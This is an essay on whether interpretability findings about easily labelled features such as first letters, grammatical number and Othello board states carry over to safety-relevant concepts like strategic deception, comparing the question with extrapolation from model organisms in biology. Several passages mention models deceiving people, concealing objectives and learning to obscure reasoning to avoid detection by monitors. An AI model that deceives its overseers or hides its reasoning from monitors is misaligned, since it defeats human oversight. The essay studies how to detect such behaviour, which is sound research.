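# Do interpretability results on easily labelled features transfer to safety-relevant concepts?

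## Features that are easy to label and concepts that matter for safety

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model turns its input into output. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and much of it involves building tools to find specific information inside them. To test such a tool, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. For example, they can use a line of code to check whether a word starts with S. It is harder to establish whether a model is deceiving the person it is talking to, because no program or reference work provides the answer and the model's own account is unreliable.

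Researchers often test their tools on spelling or grammar and hope that the results will also hold for deception. A property such as the first letter of a word is a *convenient feature*, meaning that its correct label can be computed or looked up. Deception is a *target concept*, a safety-relevant concept to which researchers hope the result will apply. A *ground-truth label* is one known to be correct independently of the tool being tested. A *transfer claim* is the claim that a result obtained on a convenient feature also holds for a target concept.

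### Activations, probes, autoencoders and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. At any layer, it equals the starting list plus everything the layers so far have added to it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The numbers at each layer are the model's *activations*. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google often used in this literature, has 2,304 of them for every token at every layer.

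A single activation seldom has a clear meaning. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers first tried to interpret networks neuron by neuron and found that single neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers now mostly look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives a strength. With activations (2, 1, −1) and direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the strength is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2. A direction is a good candidate for how the model represents a concept if the strength is high whenever the concept is present and low otherwise, and if pushing the activations along the direction changes the model's output to match. Researchers use the word *feature* both for such an internal structure and for the property in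 the text.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation rather than a law, because some of what models compute does not fit it. So a model that has a direction for first letters may not have one for deception.

A *probe* is the simplest way of finding a direction. The researcher runs labelled examples through the model, stores the activations at one layer, and fits a small classifier to them:

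p = sigmoid(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the direction to be fitted and b is an offset. The sigmoid maps the result to between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability that the property is present. The model's weights stay fixed while w and b are fitted. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016), working on image recognition, suggested thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points in a network.

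The comparison makes the probe look a little better than it is, because a probe gets its calibration from the labels the researcher supplies. A successful probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. In one set of experiments that the review describes, probes could recover a property from models trained on a task for which that property was useless.

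A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, does without labels during training. It is a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, give its two halves, an encoder and a decoder, as follows (with ReLU as the usual choice of non-linear step):

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

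The encoder turns the activations a into a much longer list f, and the ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The decoder then multiplies each non-zero entry by its own direction and adds the results to produce â, an approximation of a. Training shrinks the gap between a and â. In the standard version, it also penalises large entries in f, so most entries end up at zero. Each learned direction, together with its value on a given input, is called a *latent*. One SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined has about 16,000 latents, with about 59 active at a time.

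Unlike a probe, an SAE latent can be learned without labels, and nobody specifies in advance what it should represent. Someone looks at the texts on which it takes its highest values, notices that they are nearly all words beginning with S, and names it accordingly. Researchers need to check the latent against labels before they have good reason to trust that name. Chanin and colleagues used such checks to find feature absorption, in which a general latent stays at zero on some inputs because a more specific latent has taken over its role there.

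A *circuit* is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a much-studied example, a competent model continues "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna", and researchers look for the smallest set of components that can reproduce this behaviour. The experimenter writes the sentences from a template, so the correct name is always known.

### Scoring a detector against labels

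Probes and latents both yield detectors, which give each input a score. Suppose a detector for "starts with S" gives ten words the scores below, and the researcher counts any score above 0.5 as a yes.

| Word | Score | Starts with S? |
|---|---|---|
| sun | 0.90 | yes |
| salt | 0.80 | yes |
| city | 0.70 | no |
| stone | 0.60 | yes |
| cellar | 0.55 | no |
| table | 0.30 | no |
| ship | 0.20 | yes |
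| moon | 0.15 | no |
| dog | 0.10 | no |
| green | 0.05 | no |

The detector flags five words, and three of them start with S. Its *precision*, the share of flagged items that are correct, is 3/5, or 0.60. Four words in the list start with S and the detector catches three, so its *recall* is 3/4, or 0.75. It wrongly flags two of the six other words, so its *false-positive rate* is 2/6, or 0.33. Papers often combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, called F1, which is 0.67 here.

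All of these depend on where the researcher puts the threshold. Lowering it to 0.18 would catch "ship" and bring recall to 1, but would also flag "table". *AUROC* doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The four positives and six negatives form 24 pairs. "Sun" and "salt" each score above all six negatives, "stone" above five and "ship" above three, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

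Precision depends heavily on how common the positives are, while AUROC and the false-positive rate do not. If a deception detector with the same recall and false-positive rate as this one were run on 100,000 conversations, 100 of them deceptive, it would catch 75 of the deceptive ones and raise 33,300 false alarms. About one alarm in 445 would be real. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC on a balanced test set and still raise too many false alarms to be a useful monitor.

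Every one of these figures also depends on the labels being correct. If a careless assistant had labelled the ten words by sound, "city" and "cellar" would count as S words and "ship" would not. The same ten scores would then give a precision, recall and AUROC of 1, with no false positives. The faulty labels would have hidden the fact that the detector responds to sound rather than spelling. Anyone can spot a spelling error in the labels by glancing at the table. It would be far harder to tell which labels were right if the ten items were conversations and the question were whether the model meant to deceive.

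### How syntax became the testing ground

Researchers have studied networks through easily labelled properties for about a decade. Belinkov traces probing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that language systems then used to represent words. Barez and colleagues place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019.

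At the time, systems turned whole sentences into lists of numbers that nobody could read. Researchers usually compared two such systems by using each in an application, such as judging whether a review was favourable, and seeing which did better, but this revealed little about what either had stored. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) instead tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, its words and their order from the numbers.

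Adi and colleagues found that a classifier could often recover a sentence's length, sorted into eight ranges, from the average of its word embeddings. It was right 45 to 65 per cent of the time, against about 20 per cent for always guessing the most common range. This was surprising because averaging should discard length. Accuracy barely fell when they replaced every word with a random one, so the classifier was not relying mainly on the particular words. Their explanation was that an average of many numbers scattered around zero lies closer to zero than an average of a few, so longer sentences have smaller averages. They acknowledged that such tasks do not measure how well a system handles syntax or meaning, and hoped that later work would extend the approach to higher-level properties.

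Grammatical number was a harder feature but just as easy to label. An English verb agrees with its subject even when other nouns come between them, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, gave a network the words before a verb and had it predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. They only had to find a present-tense verb in Wikipedia and note its form to make an example, and they collected about 1.35 million examples.

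With that many examples, they could pick out the hard ones. The network erred on only 0.83 per cent of sentences overall, but where the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does from "keys", the error rate rose to between 5 and 7 per cent. With four such nouns between the subject and the verb, it was 17.6 per cent. The overall figure was low mostly because ordinary sentences are easy. This tested the network's predictions more than its activations, but the two kinds of work developed together. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) describes number agreement as having become a standard test of what language models know about syntax.

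Labels that are easy to produce can still be wrong. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, built ten probing tasks, including verb tense, subject number and the depth of the grammatical tree, each with 100,000 training sentences. They used an automatic parser to label the data for several of these tasks. A team member with linguistic training checked 200 sentences per task and found the parser's labels correct in 84 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the task. That is a fair amount of error, but one competent person could measure it in an afternoon.

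The same simplicity made it possible to show that probe results can be misleading. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a probe might learn a task from its training labels instead of reading the answer from the activations. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained probes to predict these tags, which a probe could do well only by memorising them. On real parts of speech, a linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy and a more flexible probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3. On the random tags, the linear probe reached 71.2 per cent and the flexible one 92.8. The flexible probe's success on the real task was therefore much weaker evidence about the model than the linear probe's, a difference that the real-task scores alone would not have revealed.

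Researchers had good reason to keep studying easily labelled features after the field moved on from recurrent networks, where the practice began. A corpus and a short script supply the labels. A linear probe is quick to fit, and the fitting problem has no false optima. When a result is wrong, someone can usually find the sentences responsible and read them. Few other parts of interpretability offer all of these advantages, and in a young field with few firm results, it made sense for researchers to choose problems where they could check their work.

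### The features researchers use and the concepts they want

Four kinds of convenient feature recur in work on current language models. The simplest is spelling, usually the first letter of a word. Researchers still use grammatical number, as they did in the earlier period, and the task with two names has become a standard example for circuits. The fourth kind comes from board games. Researchers have trained small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, on written records of Othello games and then looked for the state of the board in the activations. Chanin and colleagues recount that the first attempts used non-linear probes and that linear probes were later found to work too. The rules of the game determine the position after every move, so the correct label for each square is known with certainty.

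The target concepts come from the reasons people give for doing interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition first among the field's goals. Barez and colleagues describe monitors that would read activations for malicious intent, or for objectives that a model is concealing. Deception gets the most attention. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define the kind that worries them, *strategic deception*, as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. Confident labels for it are scarce because labelling it requires knowing what a model believes and is trying to achieve, whereas a word's first letter can be read directly from the text.

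Some researchers extend findings about easily labelled features to safety-relevant concepts. Chanin and colleagues ran their experiments on first letters, but they present the gaps they found in SAE latents as a particular problem for anyone who needs a latent to track bias or deceptive behaviour completely. This is a cautious transfer claim because it extends a failure of the tool, rather than a success, from spelling to deception.

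## Stating what is supposed to transfer

Suppose a team trains a probe that identifies plural subjects almost perfectly, and ends its paper by hoping that the result will transfer to deception. The team could mean that a detector trained on one concept will also work on another. It may mean that the same method will work again with a new probe and new labels. Or it may mean that if the model represents grammatical number as a single direction, it represents deception that way too. If the probe had failed, the team might have warned that the failure would recur with deception. These four claims need different evidence, and a paper can support one without supporting the others.

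### Four claims and the evidence for them

A trained detector transfers if it still works on a different kind of input without any change to its weights. Researchers claim this for related concepts, not for pairs as different as "starts with S" and lying. For example, they train a probe on falsehoods they instructed a model to tell, then run it on a model that is deceiving people for its own ends. The direct evidence of transfer would be a good score on correctly labelled cases of strategic deception.

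Smith and colleagues allow that such a detector might work. They note that people can already steer models reasonably well with a direction taken from one pair of prompts, so very simple data are sometimes enough. But they object that nobody can test the detector without those labelled cases. A developer would want such a test before responding to a detection with a costly step, such as pausing a deployment.

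Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a concept may occupy several dimensions of the activations. Probes trained on different datasets can then learn different directions, each capturing only part of the concept. A probe trained on one kind of lie could therefore miss another kind, even if the model represents the two in closely related ways.

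A method transfers if the same kind of probe works when fitted in the same way to new labels. This claim is easier to support because researchers can test a method on dozens of concepts, but many successes are weaker evidence if the concepts are all alike. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a stand-in task supports a stronger conclusion only when it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on that task but fail on the real target. They address this to researchers who want to judge interpretability methods by such tasks.

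If a linear probe succeeds on grammatical number, models may store all concepts as directions, or only those that a nearby word determines. Success on verb tense would hardly help decide between these explanations, but success on the state of an Othello board would, because it depends on every move so far. Even if the method would work on deception, it may be impossible to use, because a probe needs labels for the new concept.

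One clear failure refutes the claim that a tool always works. But to predict that the failure will recur, researchers have to know what caused it and show that the cause is also present for the target concept.

A claim about representation is about the model, not the tool, and stronger claims need stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, with a model's refusal of harmful requests as their example. If the activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can conclude that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that they affect refusal under the conditions tested. To claim that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific prompt it complied with, the researcher needs evidence about what would have happened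 in that run. That evidence would not show that the same change works on other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence. Much depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", so the figure reflects loose wording more than wrong results. But loose wording allows a finding that one concept can be decoded to become a claim about the mechanism behind another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the same problem in neuroscience, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see.

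The level of description also matters. In work that Hu and colleagues review, a circuit's algorithm stays fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, while the components that implement it change. Individual SAE latents can also differ between training runs, even though together they cover the same region of the activations. A claim about the steps models use to work out agreement may therefore transfer even when a claim about which latent is responsible does not.

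A detector for one concept may fail on another even when the same claim about representation is true of both. Suppose a model represents plural subjects along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and deception along (0, 0, 1). Both concepts are directions, but an activation of (0, 0, 5), a strong sign of deception, scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 0 on the plural probe.

Instances of deception may also have no internal pattern in common. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could notice and exploit this habit, but the program may contain nothing that represents "discovered attack", because its search finds each such move separately. The example shows that a pattern in behaviour need not have a matching pattern inside, though Smith and colleagues think this exact arrangement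 is unlikely in a language model.

### How the usual test features differ from deception

Each of these claims is more plausible the more closely the convenient feature resembles the target in ways that affect the tool. The table compares three common test features with strategic deception. Several entries in the last column are guesses, because nobody has the labelled cases needed to check them.

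| | First letter | Grammatical number | Othello board state | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token or context | The token alone | Usually the word itself; for the verb a model has yet to predict, the subject | Context: every move so far | Context, plus the model's beliefs and goals |
| How common | Every word has one | Several instances in most sentences | Every position in a game record, and nowhere else | Unknown; possibly absent from the natural behaviour of 2025 models |
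| Single or hierarchical | Hierarchical: "short" implies "starts with S" | Hierarchical: "dogs" implies "plural" | 64 squares, with no obvious hierarchy | Probably hierarchical: bluffing and feigned incompetence both imply it |
| Depends on the model's beliefs | No | No | No | Yes |
| Used by the model | Yes, when a prompt calls for spelling | Yes, in choosing verb forms | Probably: researchers can edit it as well as read it | Unknown; there may be no single thing to use |
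| Pressure to hide | None | None | None | Yes, since exposure defeats the purpose |

Board state in Othello is the best match for deception in the first row and perhaps the worst in the third, while the reverse is true of first letters. Othello is therefore the better test of whether a method copes with long contexts, and spelling or grammatical number is the better test of whether it copes with hierarchies. Number is also useful because a researcher can change one row while keeping the concept the same. The number of "keys" is visible in the word itself but the number of a verb eight words later is not, so comparing a tool's scores on the two shows how much it relies on the token.

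No such adjustment deals with the rows on beliefs and hiding, where all three test features have the same entry. The pressure to hide is especially awkward because a model that deceives strategically has a reason to avoid detection, whereas a word still begins with S however many probes researchers train to detect it. Smith and colleagues warn that training can add to this pressure, since a model whose written reasoning affects its reward may learn to obscure that reasoning. A method could therefore work perfectly on every convenient feature in the table and still fail on a concept that a model is under pressure to hide.

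### From an easy feature to a hard one

People who report failures on simple features often take them to imply that if a tool can't reliably identify a word's first letter, it shouldn't be trusted to detect deception. This argument is strong, partly because the failure is well established. The first-letter labels are indisputably correct, so the errors must come from the tool.

Naming a latent after its top examples can also be misleading. The top examples of the "starts with S" latent did not show that it failed to activate on "short". Chanin and colleagues could discover this only because they had an independent list of S words. For a latent that seems to track deception, researchers may have only the top examples to judge it by.

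The argument predicts failure only if deception is at least as hard for the tool as spelling is, and this premise is its weak point. First letters are easy for people to label, but that doesn't make them easy for a model to represent or for an SAE to isolate. A language model receives "short" as an entry number in its vocabulary, not as a series of letters, so it has to learn the spelling indirectly, from things like acronyms, rhymes and passages in which someone spells a word out. The first letter is then something like a memorised fact about each token, and it seldom helps to predict the next word. Whether a character in a story is lying may help much more. Spelling could therefore be an unusually bad case, in which a tool fails for reasons that don't apply to deception.

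*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) suggests that the mechanisms most likely to recur across models are those with functions closely tied to token sequences, not those that researchers define in advance through abstract human ideas. Spelling fits this criterion poorly because the model does not receive individual letters as input, and deception fits it poorly because it is an abstract human idea. The criterion therefore gives a reason to doubt that the mechanisms for either will recur across models, but no reason to rank one above the other.

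The explanation for feature absorption does not involve letters, which is the best reply to the weak point. SAE training rewards using few latents at a time. If "short" always comes with "starts with S", the SAE can fold the S direction into its "short" latent and leave the general "starts with S" latent off, so that one latent is active instead of two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features unrelated to language. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared in that pair but not in the remaining two. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, states more generally that training favours absorption whenever one concept implies another.

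In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on the outputs of three image encoders and looked at pairs such as "tennis" and "tennis racket". They found absorption, as in the spelling work, along with a softer version in which the general latent stays on but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. The pattern was similar for all three encoders, which suggests that it comes from how SAEs are trained rather than what the encoders represent. Labels were less certain than in spelling, so Grandien and colleagues mostly had to infer which latent was the parent of which from how often the two were active together.

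A mathematical treatment shows why it matters to say exactly which failure is supposed to recur. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a family such as fruit, with k of its members (apple, pear and so on) active at once. All members share a direction of length 1, each adds a direction of its own of length α, and every active latent costs λ. One latent per member costs kλ and reconstructs the activations exactly. A single fruit latent costs only λ but loses what is particular to each member, an error of α²k. The fruit latent is therefore cheaper when

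λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5 and k = 2, the threshold is 0.5. With k = 1 there is no threshold, because using the latent for the one active member always gives a lower loss.

Zhang and colleagues then studied SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, a small open language model, using noun families from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. They measured how much more closely an SAE's directions matched a family as a whole than its individual members. The theory implies that this gap should be smaller where the threshold is higher. On held-out families, the correlations between the gap and the threshold were −0.605 at layer 6 and −0.914 at layer 11. They had abandoned a preregistered measure because it mostly reflected family size, but they settled on the replacement before scoring these families.

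This is good evidence that sparsity distorts hierarchies of meaning as well as of spelling. It is weaker evidence that the S latent's failure to fire on "short" will recur, because in *HiPACE* a general latent replaces the specific ones, while on "short" a specific latent replaced the general one. Each token is only one word, so the spelling case has k = 1, where the formula predicts no replacement. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "absorption" in the literature and warn that results are hard to reconcile across them.

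The argument from easy features to hard concepts is therefore strongest when it rests on the cause of the failure. If a model has a general representation of deception, and more specific ones that never occur without it, there is good reason to expect an SAE's general deception latent to fail to activate on some instances of deception. Whether models represent deception this way is an open question. The argument also applies only to the tool that failed. Linear probes did better than every SAE on first letters, so absorption is no reason to abandon probes. Passing the spelling test doesn't show that a tool will work on hard concepts, because hierarchy is the only difficulty in the last column of the table that the test covers.

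### The same concept in a different model

So far we have considered transfer between concepts within the same model. Researchers also want results to carry over from the model they studied to others, including ones that do not exist yet. Philosophers of biology similarly distinguish an organism's representational target, the phenomenon researchers use it to study, from its representational scope, the range of species it stands for. Someone who applies a result about grammatical number in Gemma 2 2B to deception in next year's largest model is changing both the concept and the model, and needs evidence that the result holds across each change.

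Trott asks what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism. The question concerns attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier tokens while it processes the current one. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, a plain-language account of the work, Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small model track noun phrases. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to do this if someone retrains the model from a different random start. If anything transfers, it must be something other than which numbered heads do the job.

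Neuroscientists face the same difficulty, since no two brains match cell for cell, and they compare cells by function, connections, gene expression and so on. Trott proposes five axes of correspondence for language models:

- Functional: components in both models do the same job, wherever they are.
- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
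- Relational: they connect to other components in similar ways, for example by always following a certain other kind of head.
- Configurational: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations.

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two circuits the same. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence, and disagreement can be informative too.

Trott first tried the scheme on about the simplest mechanism available, heads that attend to the previous token. The models came from Pythia, a family of open English-language models released with repeated training runs and snapshots from each run. Trott used four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and nine random seeds of each, for a total of 36 runs. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights. Trott examined each run at 16 points in training, using sentences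 from ten English stories.

The score for a head h on a sentence of n tokens is the average weight that it puts on the token just before the current one:

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summing from i = 2 to n

Here A_h(i, i − 1) is the weight that the head gives to token i − 1 while the model processes token i. In a five-token sentence with weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8, the score is 0.8.

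In all four model sizes, strong previous-token heads tended to emerge at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion of the roughly 300 billion tokens in the full run. A single curve fitted to the strongest heads from all the runs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation. Curves from individual runs had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. But in larger models the heads appeared somewhat earlier, strengthened faster and reached a higher peak.

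The heads' position was less consistent. In the smallest model, which has six layers, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers generally attended less to the previous token. But the heads' position in one model was a poor guide to their position in another.

The models had the same design and the same training data, which is a very favourable case for reusing a detector, yet a rule such as "look in layer 3" would often have failed. A probe also depends on the particular model, because its weights refer to that model's activations, and models of different sizes usually have lists of activations of different lengths. A method can move to a new model much more easily, because researchers can fit a new probe there if they have labels.

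Trott's study does not address the functional axis, because it measured where the heads attend and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. Trott cites earlier work that followed several circuits through training in the Pythia models, including one for subject–verb agreement, and found their development fairly well aligned across model sizes. This is some evidence of transfer between models for grammatical number. A similar comparison for deception would be much harder because it would need labelled cases in every model, whereas Trott could measure attention to the previous token directly from the attention weights, without labels.

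## How biologists justify extrapolating from one species to another

Biologists have long studied one species to learn about another, and they too have often started with whatever was easiest to work on. The fruit fly became central to genetics because it is small, breeds fast and is easy to keep in large numbers. Its seasonal life cycle also fits the academic calendar, which may have helped, as Levy and Currie mention in *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* (2015). None of this is a reason to expect a finding in flies to hold in people. Biologists needed other reasons to extrapolate, and philosophers still disagree about which of those reasons are good.

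### Choosing a convenient organism

In 1929 the physiologist August Krogh wrote that a great many problems can be "most conveniently studied" on some particular animal. Biologists still cite Krogh's principle more than any other criterion for choosing an organism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). Krogh and Christian Bohr had studied breathing in tortoises because a tortoise's windpipe divides high up in the neck, which let them examine each lung separately. Later physiologists chose the squid because one of its nerve fibres is so large that the voltage across its membrane is much easier to control.

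Philosophers call an animal chosen in this way a Krogh organism, and distinguish it from a model organism such as the fruit fly or the mouse. A Krogh organism gives researchers access to one process through an unusual and often extreme feature. They seldom breed standard strains of it or build databases around it, and they don't usually generalise from it. They do all three with model organisms, and expect results on many topics to hold for many other species. The difference matters because the feature that makes a Krogh organism convenient, such as the tortoise's unusual windpipe, is often what makes it untypical.

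Studying how a language model represents a word's first letter is somewhat like studying a Krogh organism, a species chosen because it is convenient for investigating a particular problem. Researchers chose first letters because a line of code can label them, but most of what a language model represents can't be labelled that way.

Convenience plays a large part in the choice of model organisms too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists twenty criteria that Dietrich and colleagues drew from biologists' accounts of their choices, including ease of supply, cost and training requirements. Only two of the twenty, comparative potential and translational potential, are directly about whether results will carry over. Levy and Currie discuss a complaint by the biologists Bolker and Raff that animals that are easy to experiment on tend to lack complex life cycles and some kinds of developmental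 flexibility. A sample picked for convenience can therefore leave out the cases people most want to learn about. Features that a script can label may be a similarly biased sample, because a script can label only what is on the surface of a text or follows from fixed rules.

Jessica Bolker also distinguishes two ways researchers use organisms. An exemplar represents a larger group to which it belongs, as the zebrafish represents vertebrates in research on embryos. A surrogate replaces a particular target, usually humans, as a rat does in a drug test. An exemplar has to be typical of its group, but a surrogate can be quite atypical as long as it responds to the treatment as its target would. Researchers sometimes use a surrogate without knowing what causes the disease they are studying. Ankeny and Leonelli reply in *Model Organisms* (2020) that the best-known model organisms often serve as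 both exemplars and surrogates.

The distinction is still useful for interpretability. Someone who studies grammatical number to learn how models represent concepts in general is using it as an exemplar, and has to show that it is a typical concept. Someone who trains a probe on lies told under instruction, and hopes to use it on a model that lies for its own ends, is using the instructed lies as a surrogate. They only need the two kinds of lie to be alike, but the likeness has to be in whatever the probe responds to.

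### Four accounts of what justifies the step

Ankeny and Leonelli introduced the distinction between an organism's representational scope (the species it represents) and its representational target (the phenomena it is used to study). They argue that model organisms are special because researchers give them both a wide scope and a wide target, and because a community with shared strains, databases and methods supports both.

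This describes biologists' practice well, but researchers can be wrong when they attribute a wide scope to the fly. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, broadly agrees with Ankeny and Leonelli but objects that they leave justification mostly unexplored. Sartori asks for a key, a rule for turning a property of the model into a property of the target, like the scale on a map. For a drug dose, the key might be to multiply by body weight.

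Other keys for translating results between species are less simple. In vertebrates, one protein is the main driver of folding DNA into domains. In flies, its counterpart appears at only 28 per cent of the borders between domains, and other proteins are probably more important. A fly result about those other proteins would be false of humans if read literally, but it could be true if the key matched proteins by the job they do.

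A key only specifies what the researcher is claiming. Sartori compares this to a treasure map, whose legend lets a reader work out where the cross is even if nothing is buried there. Ankeny and Leonelli's best reply is that the evidence comes from everything else the community knows, including which mechanisms evolution has conserved. Sartori accepts this, but adds that researchers can't use such knowledge until they say exactly what they are inferring. People who hope that results on grammatical number will hold for deception have seldom been that specific. A verb's number depends on its subject, and it isn't obvious what would correspond to the subject in a case of deception.

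Levy and Currie think it is misleading to compare model organisms with theoretical models. A theorist who writes down equations for predators and prey knows what went into them, whereas a fly comes from the wild, and biologists treat it as a *specimen*, a sample from a larger class. Biologists then need a reason to think the sample is representative, and Levy and Currie describe two kinds of reason.

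The first justification is circumstantial evidence. Hodgkin and Huxley worked out the mechanism of the nerve impulse in 1952 by experimenting on the squid's giant nerve fibre. Other work had already shown that sodium and potassium had similar effects in frogs, crustaceans and algae. This coarse similarity made it reasonable to expect that the detailed mechanism would be similar too.

The second justification is shared ancestry. If a trait is common among the members of a family that biologists can examine, the family's common ancestor probably had it, and a descendant that nobody has examined probably has it too. For example, nobody has measured the metabolism of a live colossal squid, which weighs about half a ton and lives in the deep sea. The biologists Rosa and Seibel estimated it in 2010 from smaller squid in the same family. They concluded that the colossal squid needs far less food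 than other top predators in its waters, and so probably floats and waits for prey instead of chasing it.

Shared ancestry is a common cause of traits in both species, so it gives biologists a reason to expect similarities that nobody has checked for. This reason is stronger for basic biological machinery, which usually changes slowly. It is weaker where bacteria have passed genes between lineages, because that makes ancestry harder to trace.

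Sartori objects that many organisms aren't specimens in this sense, because researchers have to translate the property they find in the organism before it is true of the target, as with the folding proteins. Sartori adds that every scientific model depends on background assumptions, so relying on assumptions about ancestry does not set organisms apart. Levy and Currie could accept most of this. Common descent is still an unusually good reason to expect two species to be alike, whether we call a fly a specimen or a model, and few other sciences have anything like it.

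Marcel Weber puts more weight on intervention. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an organism is valuable because researchers can manipulate it under controlled conditions, identify causal relationships, and generalise them. Much of the work is preparation, such as breeding strains and developing techniques that biologists later use on other animals. The obvious objection is that a well-controlled experiment on flies shows what causes what in flies, and applying the result to humans takes a further argument. Weber's best reply is probably that the techniques are useful even when the findings don't transfer, because biologists can use them to repeat the experiment in another species. People who study first-letter features can defend their work in the same way, provided that someone can eventually repeat the experiment on deception.

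LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, are much more sceptical. They have no objection to using animals as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then test on people. They object to treating a result in animals as good evidence of what will happen in people. That is an argument by analogy: the animal and the human share properties a to e, the animal also has f, so the human probably has f. For a causal conclusion, they set three conditions:

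1. The shared properties are causal.
2. They are causally connected with f.
3. There are no causally relevant differences between the animal and the human.

The third condition is the main problem. Rats, pigs and people all dispose of phenol, a toxic compound, by attaching a substance that makes it dissolve in water. People attach sulphate to 80 per cent of it and glucuronic acid to 12 per cent. Rats attach sulphate to 45 per cent and glucuronic acid to 40 per cent, while pigs attach glucuronic acid to 95 per cent. The three species do the same job in different ways, so similar function is poor evidence of similar mechanism.

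LaFollette and Shanks thought the phenol example showed that ancestry also misleads, because they believed humans were more closely related to pigs than to rats. Genetic evidence has since placed rodents closer to humans, so the example no longer supports that point. But they also report that rats and mice, which are close relatives, give the same result for only 70 per cent of substances in tests for chemically induced cancer.

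Sharing most of a mechanism may not be enough either. Suppose an animal has parts a, b, c, d and e, and a human has a, b, c, x and y. We can rely on a drug that acts on a, b and c to have the same effect in both only if those parts work independently of the others. LaFollette and Shanks argue in *Causal Disanalogy I* (1996) that evolution makes such independence unlikely, because a change in one part of an organism often forces adjustments elsewhere.

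The third condition is arguably too strict. LaFollette and Shanks themselves call a complete causal match an incredibly strong condition, even within one species. Read strictly, it would stop doctors from applying a trial's results to anyone who wasn't in it. A workable condition would cover only the differences that would change the answer, and the philosopher Daniel Steel has tried to provide one.

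### The extrapolator's circle

Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) starts with a policy called simple induction, which is to assume that a causal relationship in one population also holds in related ones unless researchers have a specific reason to doubt it. Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, points out that this policy permits extrapolation most freely where people know least. People in a new field know little about either the stand-in or the target, so they know of few differences between them. The policy also gives no guidance once somebody finds a difference.

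Interpretability is a new field in this sense. Nobody has shown that language models represent deception differently from grammatical number, but hardly anyone has had the means to show it.

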